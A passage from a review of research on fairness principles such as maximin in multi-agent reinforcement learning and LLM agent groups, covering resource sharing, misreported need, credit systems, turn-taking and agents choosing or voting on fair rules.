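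Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, objected that FEN defines fairness by a measure of dispersion, which does not guarantee efficiency. Their agents maximise a welfare function, such as the generalised Gini function, whose weights halve with each step up from the worst-off agent. Each agent has a selfish policy and a team policy. It often uses the selfish policy early in training, but by the middle of training it uses only the team policy. The team policy's inputs include the selfish policy's recommendation and how well the neighbouring agents are doing.

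With the Gini weights, these agents had a higher total and a higher minimum than FEN in the ghost task. In a simulation of nine road junctions, they had the shortest waiting times, while FEN had the longest total wait. Zimmer and colleagues could not use logarithms in the junction simulation because waiting counts as a negative reward, but the Gini weights work with negative numbers.

Later work also tried to balance several principles. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) argued that learners have to handle egoism, utilitarianism and egalitarianism together. In *Beyond Mandatory Federations* (2025), Dong, Li and colleagues let agents choose whether to join a cooperating federation, and reported better total welfare and fairness than several rival methods.

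In Kumar and Yeoh's 2025 framework, agents learn ordinary $Q$-values without considering fairness, and a central arbitrator adjusts those values before allocating resources. For each agent's possible action, the arbitrator estimates how much the agent's gain would improve fairness if nobody else's position changed. It lowers the value of a well-off agent's action when giving the resource to someone else would improve fairness more. A designer can change the weight on fairness, or the fairness criterion, without retraining the agents.

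Kumar and Yeoh prove that, if the $Q$-values are accurate and no agent ends up worse off, the separate estimates never add up to more than the true joint improvement. This holds for maximin, but the sum can be far too low when agents tie for the lowest value. If three agents have 7, 7 and 20 and the first two each gain 3, the minimum rises from 7 to 10. But either gain alone leaves the minimum at 7, so both estimates are zero. A central arbitrator alone therefore doesn't remove the problem that RAWL·E agents have with ties.

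One test simulated 1,000 shared taxis in Manhattan. Giving fairness a high weight in a variant of an earlier method left drivers' trip counts less equal than making no adjustment, while the new framework kept reducing the differences.

### When fairness costs output

Fairness and total output conflict when only one agent at a time can use a resource and passing it on takes time. Kumar and Yeoh test this with four agents and a single job over 100 steps. An agent that gives up the job earns nothing on that step.

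| Pattern | Total | Worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent keeps the job | 100 | 0 |
| Simple turn-taking | 50 | 12.5 |
| Best equal division | 96 | 24 |

The numbers in the last row fit one long shift per agent, with one step lost at the end of each. Equality reduces output by half when agents take short turns, but by only 4% when they take long ones. The loss therefore depends heavily on the period over which agents judge fairness. An agent that equalized results every few steps would keep handing the job over, and the worst-off agent would get about half of what long shifts would give it. Kumar and Yeoh came close to the best division by tuning two settings, without giving the arbitrator the task's length.

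Fairness and output rise together when the group needs something from every member. In another of Jiang and Lu's tasks, each product requires one part from each of five agents, so the number of products equals the smallest number of parts that any agent makes. FEN agents made 48 products, selfish agents 19, and agents maximising the group's average 9. Agents trained directly on the minimum made only 20, even though maximising the minimum also maximises output in this task.

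The berry worlds lie in between. Sharing raises the total only if it keeps alive an agent that later picks more berries. Woodgate and Ajmeri's maximin society had longer episodes and a higher total, which fits this pattern. The egalitarian society's total may instead be low because its sanction discourages well-off agents from picking berries. Their picking widens the differences between agents, but leaves nobody else worse off. Maximin does not discourage it, which is an advantage if a designer cares about output as well as the worst-off.

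Nearly all these experiments measure how much each agent gets, not which norms the agents share. Wei and colleagues come closest to measuring norms by classifying trained agents as cleaners or free riders. The RAWL·E study's method of counting norms could even miss the unfairness. In Xu and colleagues' utilitarian group, two of seven agents harvested and the other five did not. With a threshold of 90%, neither harvesting nor not harvesting would count as a norm, although the inequality arose because the agents followed different rules.

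## Hidden well-being, short horizons and partners who do not share the principle

RAWL·E agents read every neighbour's well-being directly from the simulation. Outside a simulation, an agent can often see what others do but not how they are faring. RAWL·E agents also judge fairness one step at a time and have only played with other RAWL·E agents. These conditions make maximin easier to apply, and research on other agents shows what can go wrong without them.

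### Estimating how others are doing

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, built agents that never see one another's rewards. During training, each agent $i$ sees its own rewards, along with everything the other agents observe and do. It uses this information as follows:

1. It trains a network $f_i$ to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next.
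2. It applies the same network to another agent's experience, $\hat{r}_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o'_j)$. The result estimates the reward that $i$ would have received in $j$'s place.
3. It keeps a running total of these estimates for each agent, in which older rewards count for less.
4. It puts the totals into an ordinary social preference, such as benevolence towards the average neighbour or the inequity-aversion formula with envy and guilt.

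A running total of reward makes an agent that has just cleaned the river look badly off, because the apples have not grown yet. Some versions therefore add a look-ahead, which is $i$'s own prediction of the future reward available from $j$'s position.

The table shows average results over eight training runs, with five agents in Clean Up and seven in Commons Harvest.

| Agents | Clean Up: total | Worst-off | Commons Harvest: total | Worst-off |
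|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5.4 | 211 | 27.9 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Benevolent, estimates | 1,286 | 83.1 | 416 | 8.5 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 95.9 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates | 1,353 | 251.5 | 271 | 0.3 |

In Clean Up, the worst-off agent did better when agents had to estimate each other's rewards than when they saw the true ones. Benevolent agents that saw the true rewards split into eaters and cleaners, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents that used estimates each took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. However, only the agents with estimates had the look-ahead, which roughly doubled their harvest and may explain much of their advantage.

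In Commons Harvest, the selfish group had the highest minimum in the table, which is more awkward for anyone who wants to protect the worst-off. Among benevolent agents with true rewards, one agent took about 560 of the group's total of 657. When Mohamed and colleagues chose settings by Nash welfare instead of the total, the inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards became nearly equal, but only because they produced less. Their minimum rose from 0.3 to 27.0, while their total fell from 271 to 209, about the same as the selfish group's.

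Mohamed and colleagues call this a failure of the Nash measure. By maximin it is a large improvement, but the preference achieved nothing, because the worst-off selfish agent got 27.9 without it. A control group whose agents ignored the others and only rescaled their own rewards had a minimum of 31.2. A high minimum is therefore evidence for a fairness principle only if it is higher than the minimum agents reach without one.

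This study does not include a maximin preference, which would probably be more sensitive to errors in the well-being estimates. A benevolent agent averages over its neighbours, so the errors partly cancel, whereas a maximin agent relies on the lowest estimate, which is likely to be too low. If four agents all have a well-being of 10 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate will average about 9. The maximin agent would then help whichever agent it had underestimated most, even though all four are equally well off.

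The network also learns only from its own agent's experience. Mohamed and colleagues had each agent store its rare rewarding moments, because an agent that only cleans may otherwise forget how rewarding apples are. Storing memories doesn't help with experiences the agent never had, and an agent gardening a good plot may never have come close to starving.

Two further tests made estimation harder. In one, each agent saw only a 15 by 15 window of the map. In Clean Up, the estimated rewards still had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards, but inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead harvested nothing. Agents given the true rewards also harvested nothing with the look-ahead, so the failure came from predicting a neighbour's future from an unfamiliar view. Benevolent agents that used their estimates to weight policy updates, without a look-ahead, still collected about 1,280 apples.

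In the other test, two of five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. They ate about as many apples as the rest and ended with about twice the return, whether or not the group could see true rewards. So the test does not show whether an agent makes worse decisions when it judges others by its own values. Under maximin it easily could, because a neighbour that needed twice as much food but ate the same amount would look as well fed as everyone else.

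### Misreported need

An agent could instead ask the others how they are doing, but under maximin they have a reason to understate their well-being. Suppose the true well-being of four agents is (30, 9, 7, 10) and agent 1 has a berry to give away. The berry should go to agent 3, the worst off. If agent 4 claims to be at 5, it receives the berry and rises to 20, while agent 3 stays at 7.

Some kinds of report give agents less reason to lie than reports of well-being do. In *Credit Fairness*, Zahedi and Freeman (2026) study agents that pool resources such as computing capacity. In each round, every agent reports how many units it can use, and units beyond what it can use are worthless to it. One rule, static max-min fairness, maximises the smallest allocation in each round, measured relative to what each agent contributed. An agent never gains by lying under this rule, because asking for too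 much gets it units it cannot use, and asking for too little may leave it short. A report of how much an agent can use limits what it can receive, whereas a report of low well-being gives it priority.

### Fair rounds and unfair totals

The rule that makes honesty safe does not take earlier rounds into account, so it can produce very unequal totals. Suppose agents A and B each contribute 1 unit per round, so the pool holds 2 units each round. Each agent needs 6 units over three rounds, but B needs all 6 in the last round.

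| Round | A needs | B needs | Maximin in each round (A, B) | With credits (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 5, 1 | 4, 2 |

Each round is fair by itself, because B has no use for anything in the first two rounds and an equal split gives the highest minimum in the third. Yet A ends with five times as much as B, partly because it used B's units. In Zahedi and Freeman's three-agent example, agents with the same total demand receive 4, 4 and 1, and the ratio between the amounts such agents receive can grow in proportion to the size of the group.

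Their remedy is a credit system in which an agent earns one credit for each unit it lends and loses one for each unit it borrows. In a shortage, its claim is its own contribution plus its credits. By round 3, B has 2 credits and a claim to 3 units, so it gets the whole pool and is still owed 1.

A designer could also maximise the lowest running total, but this can leave an agent worse off even though it took nothing from anyone. Suppose A needs 1 unit in every round, while B needs nothing until the third round, when it needs 2. After two rounds A has received 2 units and B none, so B gets the whole pool in round 3. A ends with 2 units but would have had 3 if it had stayed out of the pool. Credits avoid this because A never borrowed and so owes nothing.

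Zahedi and Freeman compared the rules in simulations with 50 agents and 500 rounds, taking the demands from records of a Google computing cluster. All the rules led to the same total resource use.

| Rule | Worst-off agent relative to best-off | Agents worse off than alone |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin in each round | 0.08 | 0% |
| Maximin over running totals | 0.40 | 35.8% |
| Credits | 0.26 | 0% |

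The ratio adjusts for how much each agent contributed. Running totals gave the most equal results by this measure, but left over a third of the agents worse off than they would have been alone. Even the worst-hit lost only about 4% on average. The ranking of the rules reversed when Zahedi and Freeman compared agents by how much each gained over acting alone. The choice of rule therefore depends on what counts as being badly off, which the simulation cannot determine.

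Credits also bring back a reason to lie. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule can simultaneously satisfy credit fairness, use the pool efficiently, treat agents alike regardless of their names and ensure that lying never helps. In their proof, an honest agent receives 4 useful units over five rounds. If it hides its need for 1 unit in the first round, another agent borrows that unit. The liar then has a credit, gets half a unit more in round 2 and one unit more in round 5, and ends with 4.5. This lie requires foresight, and their credit rule prevents any lie that would benefit the liar within the same round.

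Credit fairness cannot replace maximin in the garden, because credits protect agents that have given something up. The fourth gardener has a poor plot, so it has little to lend and earns few credits. Maximin protects whoever has least, including agents that never had anything to give.

The berry worlds partly avoid the problem of unequal totals because their measure of well-being carries over from earlier steps. Hunger lowers every living agent's score by the same amount, so unless the code caps health, differences between scores reflect the berries each agent has gained or given away so far. An agent that compares these scores at each step is therefore comparing running totals. If it compared only the meals in the current step, the same problem would arise as in the pool.

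### How much to remember, and whose turn it is

A designer can choose a middle ground between no memory and full memory by making older gains count for less. In the pool example, suppose each past unit loses half its weight per round. By round 3, the 4 units A has received count as 1.5, and equalising the weighted totals gives A 0.25 units and B 1.75. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) cites a paper by Kumar and Yeoh for a practical reason to do this. With an exact record of the past, the number of situations an agent must learn about grows without limit as the task gets longer.

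A drawback of fading is that an agent that had too little long ago gradually loses its claim. In the garden, this would be a mistake for as long as the early shortage still leaves the agent closer to starvation.

Equal totals can also hide long waits. If two agents win a prize in the order ABABABAB or AAAABBBB, each wins four times, but in the second case B waits four rounds for its first win. A gardener with 15 steps of life left will die if its turn comes in 20 steps, even under a plan that gives everyone the same number of berries.

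Papadopoulos and colleagues measure this in a game where agents repeatedly race for one jar of honey. An agent that arrives alone gets 100, agents that tie get much less, and nobody gets anything if everybody arrives at once. With $n$ agents, perfect turn-taking means each wins alone once in every $n$ episodes. Half of the turn-taking score compares an agent's average wait with the ideal of $n-1$ episodes, and the other half compares its solo wins with an equal share. The equality score divides the average total reward by the highest total.

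| Agents | Equality, Q-learning | Equality, random moves | Turn-taking, Q-learning | Turn-taking, random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

With eight agents, the learners earned almost identical total rewards but scored far lower on turn-taking than agents moving at random. The low score probably reflects how rarely any agent won alone more than the order in which agents won. The learners collected only 40% of the available reward, compared with 53% for random movers, so their totals were similar largely because they all interfered with one another.

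Memory can lead agents to share a burden without helping them learn to coordinate. In Escape Room, another game that Mohamed and colleagues use, at least three of five agents must pull a lever at the same step, losing 1 each, so that the others can leave and earn 10 each. The best total is 17. When agents reached it, the same three always pulled the lever, so the worst-off lost 1 in every episode.

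Mohamed and colleagues then gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated returns over roughly the last 100 episodes and reduced an agent's gains when it had been ahead. In the inequity-averse group, every agent now sometimes escaped, and the worst-off agent gained 1.27 per episode, but the total fell to 13.1. Perfect rotation would have given each agent 3.4.

The loss came from agents deciding independently. Each pulled the lever at the first step with a probability of about 0.35, so the chance that exactly three did so was $10 \times 0.35^3 \times 0.65^2 \approx 0.18$. In tests with a benevolent group, replacing the private ledgers with one shared, accurate ledger hardly helped. The agents could tell who had contributed before but had no way to agree on who should contribute next.

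### When two fair principles collide

Agents may also disagree about what division is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers designers who train their agents separately before the agents meet. In its simplest game, two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert and get nothing unless they choose the same one. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

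| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A utilitarian prefers Bach, where the payoffs sum to 5, and a maximin player prefers Stravinsky, where the lowest payoff is 2. If both players could see the same fair coin and let it decide, their average payoffs would be 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product. If the row player is a utilitarian, the column player follows maximin, and each insists on its own principle, both get 0 even though neither is selfish.

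This result is bad by maximin too, because the worse-off agent would get 1 at the Bach concert. A maximin agent that responds to what its partner does would choose Bach. The failure therefore comes from learning one ideal joint outcome and sticking to it. An agent that learned alongside utilitarians might avoid this, while one that had met only other maximin agents could have learned to hold out for its ideal outcome.

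Stastny and colleagues tested a utilitarian criterion and an inequity-averse one, which subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards from the total. They did not test maximin. In one game, two agents collect coins on a grid. Some coins can only be collected jointly and benefit one agent more than the other, while others are for a single agent. Always taking the joint coins gives the highest total, but under the inequity-averse criterion the disadvantaged agent should sometimes take a coin alone. Each agent cooperates until it detects a departure from cooperation as its own criterion defines it, and then punishes its partner, so agents sometimes punished partners for following a different fairness criterion.

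Scores run from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best result by either criterion. In one of the game's two roles, a utilitarian agent scored 0.82 with a utilitarian partner, 0.12 with an inequity-averse partner and 0.69 with a flexible partner, meaning one willing to use either criterion. Two flexible agents scored 0.91. A flexible agent first checks whether its partner's behaviour fits another criterion on its list. If it does, the agent picks a criterion from the list again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of them.

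A flexible agent can be exploited because it ends up using whatever criterion a stubborn partner insists on. In the concert game, a row player that always chooses Bach gets 4 every time, and the accommodating maximin agent gets 1.

Both concerts are equilibria, so neither player can gain by switching alone. If the column player insists on Stravinsky, the row player can get at most 2, and if the row player insists on Bach, the column player can get at most 1. Stastny and colleagues conclude that a policy that does better than such limits against a range of partners cannot be an equilibrium policy, so others can exploit it.

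In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (2026), Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues treat disagreement as normal in any society whose members rank values differently. They propose measuring how far norms and values have diverged, then either revising the norms or prompting members to reconsider their values. This would suit a garden with several principles better than fixing one in advance would, but it is a research agenda without experiments.

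### One maximin agent among selfish ones

Suppose four gardeners start with a well-being of 20. Three of them each pick a berry every 5 steps, and the fourth finds none. Over 40 steps, each of the three picks 8 berries, worth 80 points of well-being, and everyone loses 40 points to hunger. The table shows the result if the gardeners who share divide their berries equally among themselves and the fourth.

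| Who shares | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 60 | 60 | dies at step 20 |
| Agent 1 only | 20 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Agents 1, 2 and 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A lone maximin agent keeps the fourth gardener alive but sacrifices twice as much as it would if the other two helped. Those two lose nothing by leaving the work to it. The agent has still done well by its own principle, since the minimum is 20 and somebody would otherwise have starved. Maximin also limits the sacrifice, because once agent 1 is as badly off as agent 4, giving away more would lower the minimum.

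Even with that limit, a healthy agent could live off the maximin agent. If agent 2 stopped picking berries, its well-being would fall until it was among the worst-off, and agent 1 would start feeding it too. Agent 2 would have little reason to do this in the berry worlds, because foraging earns a reward. If gathering food carried a penalty instead, selfish learners might well learn this strategy.

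Nobody appears to have tested this in the berry worlds. Each society in the published experiments contains only one type of agent, and Woodgate and Ajmeri list mixed societies as future work in their paper on PriENE. The closest evidence comes from Hughes and colleagues' experiments with inequity-averse agents in Cleanup, where selfish agents exploited guilt-prone ones unless most of the group was guilt-prone. A direct test would train societies with one, two and three RAWL·E agents among baseline agents and record the well-being of each type separately. It would also need baseline agents that receive no reward for throwing.

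## Language-model agents given fairness principles

The agents described so far learn from rewards, so a designer has to express maximin as a number, but an agent built on a large language model can be given the principle as a sentence. At each turn, a program gives the model a prompt containing the rules of the task, the agent's role, a record of past events and sometimes a principle to follow. The model writes a reply, and the program turns part of it into an action, such as a number of fish to catch. Adding a single sentence to the prompt can change what the agent does on its next turn, even though the model's weights stay the same throughout.

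Norms can also form in conversation. In a simulated fishery from *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025), an agent using GPT-4o-mini caught 20 tons in one month. An agent using DeepSeek-V3 warned that the lake could not recover if everyone did the same, and suggested a limit of 10 tons each. The first agent agreed to keep to 10 if everyone else did. Bicchieri's definition of a social norm requires this kind of conditional willingness, which the berry agents cannot express. But the agreement exists only in the text that the fishing agents carry forward, and they may not keep to it.

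### Choosing a principle behind the veil

A designer can also leave the choice of principle to the agents and specify only how they deliberate. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, did this by adapting an experiment on the veil of ignorance that Frohlich and Oppenheimer had run with 34 groups of five university students. The students studied and ranked four principles for distributing income:

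- maximise the lowest income (maximin);
- maximise the average income;
- maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or floor;
- maximise the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

In four practice rounds, each student picked a principle, and a random draw then assigned the student to one of five income classes. Students earned $1 for every $10,000 of income. Each group then had to choose one principle unanimously, without knowing which distributions it would apply to. If a group did not agree, a random draw determined its members' pay.

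Deck and colleagues told their agents to behave like college students and replaced the cash with a bank balance in the prompt. The agents spoke one at a time in random order, for up to 10 rounds by default. In each round they wrote a private assessment and said whether they wanted to vote. A secret ballot then confirmed any agreement. The main comparison used three Gemini 2.5 models (Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite), and further groups used other models or languages.

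| Groups | Maximin | Average | Average with floor | Average with limited gap | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5, main comparison | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Experimental, ChatGLM-4.5-Air, Qwen3-Omni 30B | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B, Grok Code Fast 1, Grok 4 Fast | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5, English | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
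| Gemini 2.5, Mandarin | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5, Spanish | 0 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 |

Students and agents both favoured maximising the average with a floor, which protects the worst-off without giving them absolute priority. With a floor of 10, for example, this principle ranks (10.9, 100, 100, 100) above (11, 11, 11, 25), while maximin ranks the second higher. It therefore avoids Harsanyi's objection that maximin accepts large losses to others for tiny gains to the worst-off, but someone has to set the floor.

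Deck and colleagues conclude that AI groups are more uniform than human ones, because 88% of the Gemini groups chose the floor principle, compared with 68% of the student groups. With so few groups, the evidence for this gap is weak (Fisher's exact test gives $p \approx 0.08$). But the agents' individual rankings also moved closer to their group's choice than the students' did, which supports the conclusion.

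The choice of model had a clearer effect. Groups using DeepSeek, ChatGLM and Qwen chose maximin 14 times out of 33, compared with 4 out of 33 for the gpt-oss and Grok groups ($p \approx 0.01$). Deck and colleagues describe this as a difference between Chinese and US model ecosystems. Country may not be the cause, because the models also differ in size and training, and the Gemini groups, which also used US models, never chose maximin in the main comparison. Prompting in Chinese does not explain the difference either, since the Mandarin-speaking Gemini groups chose maximin only once. Language did affect whether groups agreed, and 15 of the 34 Spanish-speaking groups failed to. A designer who lets agents choose their own principle may therefore still influence the result through the choice of model and language.

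The original experiment is well known, so the models' training data probably includes descriptions of it. Some agents may be repeating its result rather than working out an answer. Repetition can't fully explain the results, because the groups that often chose maximin chose differently from the students. Deck and colleagues could test for repetition by disguising the experiment and changing the principles on offer. They warn that such findings may change when developers update the models.

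The agents in this experiment endorse a principle but never have to use it to divide anything, and their losses are numbers in a prompt.

### Dividing scarce hospital resources

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) gave an agent a principle and measured how the agent used it. Two agents divided intensive-care beds, ventilators, two medicines, nursing hours and surgery slots among eight patients. The first agent's prompt included passages that a search program retrieved from a philosophical book, such as *A Theory of Justice* for the Rawlsian framework. Its partner had either no ethical guidance or instructions to favour patients by race, age, gender, wealth and citizenship. Over three rounds, the agents proposed complete allocations, justified them and criticised each other's. There were 600 debates, one for each combination of 50 sets of patients, six ethical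 frameworks and two kinds of partner. The models were Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

Chaki and colleagues score each patient by

$$u_i = \frac{\text{number of needed resources that patient } i \text{ receives}}{\text{number of resources that patient } i \text{ needs}}.$$

Each patient's score is the fraction of the resources they need that they receive, and any amount counts as receiving a resource. A patient who needs a ventilator, medicine and nursing, and gets one unit of medicine and one hour of nursing, scores 2/3. The Rawlsian measure is the lowest score among the eight patients, and an agent could raise it by handing out token amounts. Five other measures correspond to the other frameworks.

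The table gives the average lowest score in each agent's final allocation. (Chaki and colleagues publish no results for the sixth framework, libertarianism.)

| First agent's framework | First agent, neutral partner | Neutral partner | First agent, biased partner | Biased partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.504 | 0.418 | 0.462 | 0.233 |
| Egalitarian | 0.673 | 0.573 | 0.615 | 0.283 |
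| Rawlsian | 0.668 | 0.371 | 0.593 | 0.061 |
| Prioritarian | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.711 | 0.503 |
| Care ethics | 0.703 | 0.525 | 0.615 | 0.185 |

With a neutral partner, the Rawlsian agent did less for the worst-off patient than three of the agents with other frameworks. The prioritarian agent did best. Prioritarianism gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, but not absolute priority. The utilitarian agent scored 5.17 on the utilitarian measure, lower than the prioritarian agent's 5.54. An agent can therefore argue from a principle without finding the allocation that the principle recommends. One possible reason is that philosophical passages justify a principle but don't explain how to search thousands of possible allocations for the best one.

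Chaki and colleagues argue that fairness emerges from the debate because each agent's objections correct the other's mistakes. Their averages do not establish this, because they cover only final allocations, with no first-round scores for comparison, and omit the biased agent working alone. The averages do show that the Rawlsian agent protected the worst-off patient less well when its partner was biased, and that the biased partner's own allocation left that patient with almost nothing.

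In the one debate that Chaki and colleagues publish in full, the agents allocated more medicine than they had. The first agent had the utilitarian framework, and supplies were scarcer than usual, with only 45 units of one medicine. The agent's first allocation used exactly 45. In the second round, it accepted a cut of 5 units for one patient but added 10 for another, which brought the total to 50. The partner later raised a third patient's share from 5 to 8. The final allocations required 50 and 53 units, and neither agent corrected the excess. The lowest patient score also fell, from 0.50 in the first agent's opening proposal to 0.25.

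The agents had agreed quickly about beds, ventilators and surgery. They failed to allocate the medicine because each added units for another patient without taking them from anyone, so the total exceeded the supply. Chaki and colleagues exclude such infeasible allocations from their significance tests, which makes the ethical comparison cleaner but omits a serious kind of failure. A short program that adds up the units and rejects any allocation above the supply would catch these errors.

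### GovSim and the universalisation prompt

Curvo and colleagues used the fishery from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so from a full lake each agent can safely take 10 tons a month. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in the fishery and two equivalent settings. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource from collapsing for all 12 months in 53% of runs.

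Piatti and colleagues found that survival improved when they prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same, a form of moral reasoning called universalisation. In the wording Curvo and colleagues quote, agents read that the fish stock will shrink if everyone takes more than a certain amount, and the program fills in that sustainable amount. Because agents receive this calculated limit along with the moral idea, better survival is not clear evidence that moral reasoning made the difference. In Curvo and colleagues' runs, the prompt extended survival from 1 month to 12 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, but two Llama-2 models still emptied the lake in the first month. Each GPT-4o-mini agent's total catch rose from 20 tons to 120, but the equality score was perfect with and without the prompt.

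These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2024 or earlier. GovSim is also a poor test of maximin. All its agents have the same role and the same right to fish, so sharing the largest sustainable catch equally gives both the highest total and the highest minimum.

Several studies from 2026 change the setup:

- *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes both the conversation and the universalisation prompt.
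- *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varies the relationships between agents, using GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B.
- *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) adds elected leaders.
- *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the right to take everything left in the pool.

The last of these would be a better place to test maximin because power in it is unequal. But no published study appears to have explicitly instructed separate agents in GovSim or its successors to make the worst-off agent as well off as possible.

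### Maximin as an explicit aim in Cleanup

The closest test is in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), which uses Cleanup, the game with the polluted river. A language model wrote a Python program that controls all ten agents. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, revised the first model's instructions, feedback and tools, and kept the changes that improved either the total reward or the reward of the worst-off agent, depending on the chosen objective. Each row of the table averages two runs.

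| Model writing the program | Objective | Total reward per step | Equality | Worst-off agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Maximin | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Maximin | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

An agent's reward falls by 1 each time it cleans. When the objective was to maximize total reward, the programs made some agents permanent cleaners, and the worst-off agent ended with a large loss. Maximin prevented this but reduced total reward by about 1% with Gemini and 18% with Sonnet.

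In three of the four maximin runs, Claude Opus 4.6 told the first model to rotate the duty. The rule gives agent $i$ at step $t$ the position

$$(i + \lfloor t/T \rfloor) \bmod n,$$

where $T$ is the length of a shift and $n$ the number of agents. Suppose there are ten agents, numbered 0 to 9, with shifts of 100 steps, and the agents in positions 0, 1 and 2 clean. Agent 9 starts in position 9 and harvests. At step 100 it moves to position 0 and cleans for three shifts, and then it harvests for seven. In the fourth run, all the agents switched between cleaning and harvesting together. None of the four runs that aimed at the total produced a fairness mechanism of either kind.

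The agents in Escape Room could not coordinate like this because each decided independently. Here, one program reads a common clock and assigns every turn, and no agent can skip its shift to eat apples. The experiment therefore shows that language models can design a fair schedule when asked to maximise the minimum, but not that separate agents would follow one. (Curvo and colleagues' agents did discuss taking turns when the shared task was removing rubbish from a house, but they did not always do it.)

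Gallego also tested an automatic method that improves only the written instructions. With maximin as the objective, the worst-off agent's reward averaged 143 for Gemini and −147 for Sonnet. In one Sonnet run, every agent cleaned and none ate, so they all had equal losses. Revising the instructions alone was much less reliable than revising the instructions, feedback and tools together.

### When an agent's own rule applies to it

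In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents in a GovSim fishery write laws as short programs. A checker tests each law and previews its effects before the agents vote. The five agents each need 7 fish per round, but in the harshest version the lake eventually yields only 28, enough for four. Rehm used two models from each of four families: Claude 4.5 (Haiku and Sonnet), GPT-5.4 (Mini and Nano), Qwen 3.5 (Flash and 122B) and Mistral (Small 4 and Large 3).

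When fish were plentiful, lawmaking raised the share of runs that finished without starvation from 52.5% to 75%, although the increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In the harshest version, lawmaking made almost no difference (0% compared with 2.5%). Agents often proposed laws to expel a member, but when the preview named that member, only 1.6% of these laws passed.

Maximin gives little guidance on whether to expel an agent or let it starve, because the worst-off agent fares equally badly either way if exile is as bad as starvation. Leximin favours expulsion if it saves the other four agents. Feeding everyone from savings is better under either rule. When Rehm gave the group a treasury of 100 units, 11 of 40 runs finished without starvation, and 10 of those kept all five agents. Extended reasoning also led to 11 runs without starvation, but the group removed members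 in all of them. Rehm's main measure scores the two approaches equally, while a measure of the worst-off agent would score them differently.

Rehm's agents also wrote removal rules in general terms, before a preview showed whom each rule would remove. They were therefore writing behind something like a small veil of ignorance, which lifted before the vote. In seven of the eight models, agents supported their own rule less often when it would remove them. Agents running Qwen 3.5 122B voted for their own rule 85% of the time when it would remove another agent and 3% of the time when it would remove them. So an agent's choice of a fair principle behind a veil, as in NormCoRe, may be a poor guide to how it votes once it knows its position. The two studies used different models and tasks, so a direct test would have the same agents choose a principle and then live under it in a shared fishery.

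An agent may depart from a fairness principle because it is selfish, or because it cares about others but misjudges how fast a shared fish stock grows back. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) is designed to separate these causes by estimating a model's preferences and its decision errors together, in games that include a shared resource.

Prompts can also change agents' apparent preferences. In Rehm's tests, one sentence of framing raised agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. A maximin instruction might have an equally large effect, but success with one wording would be weak evidence that it works with another.
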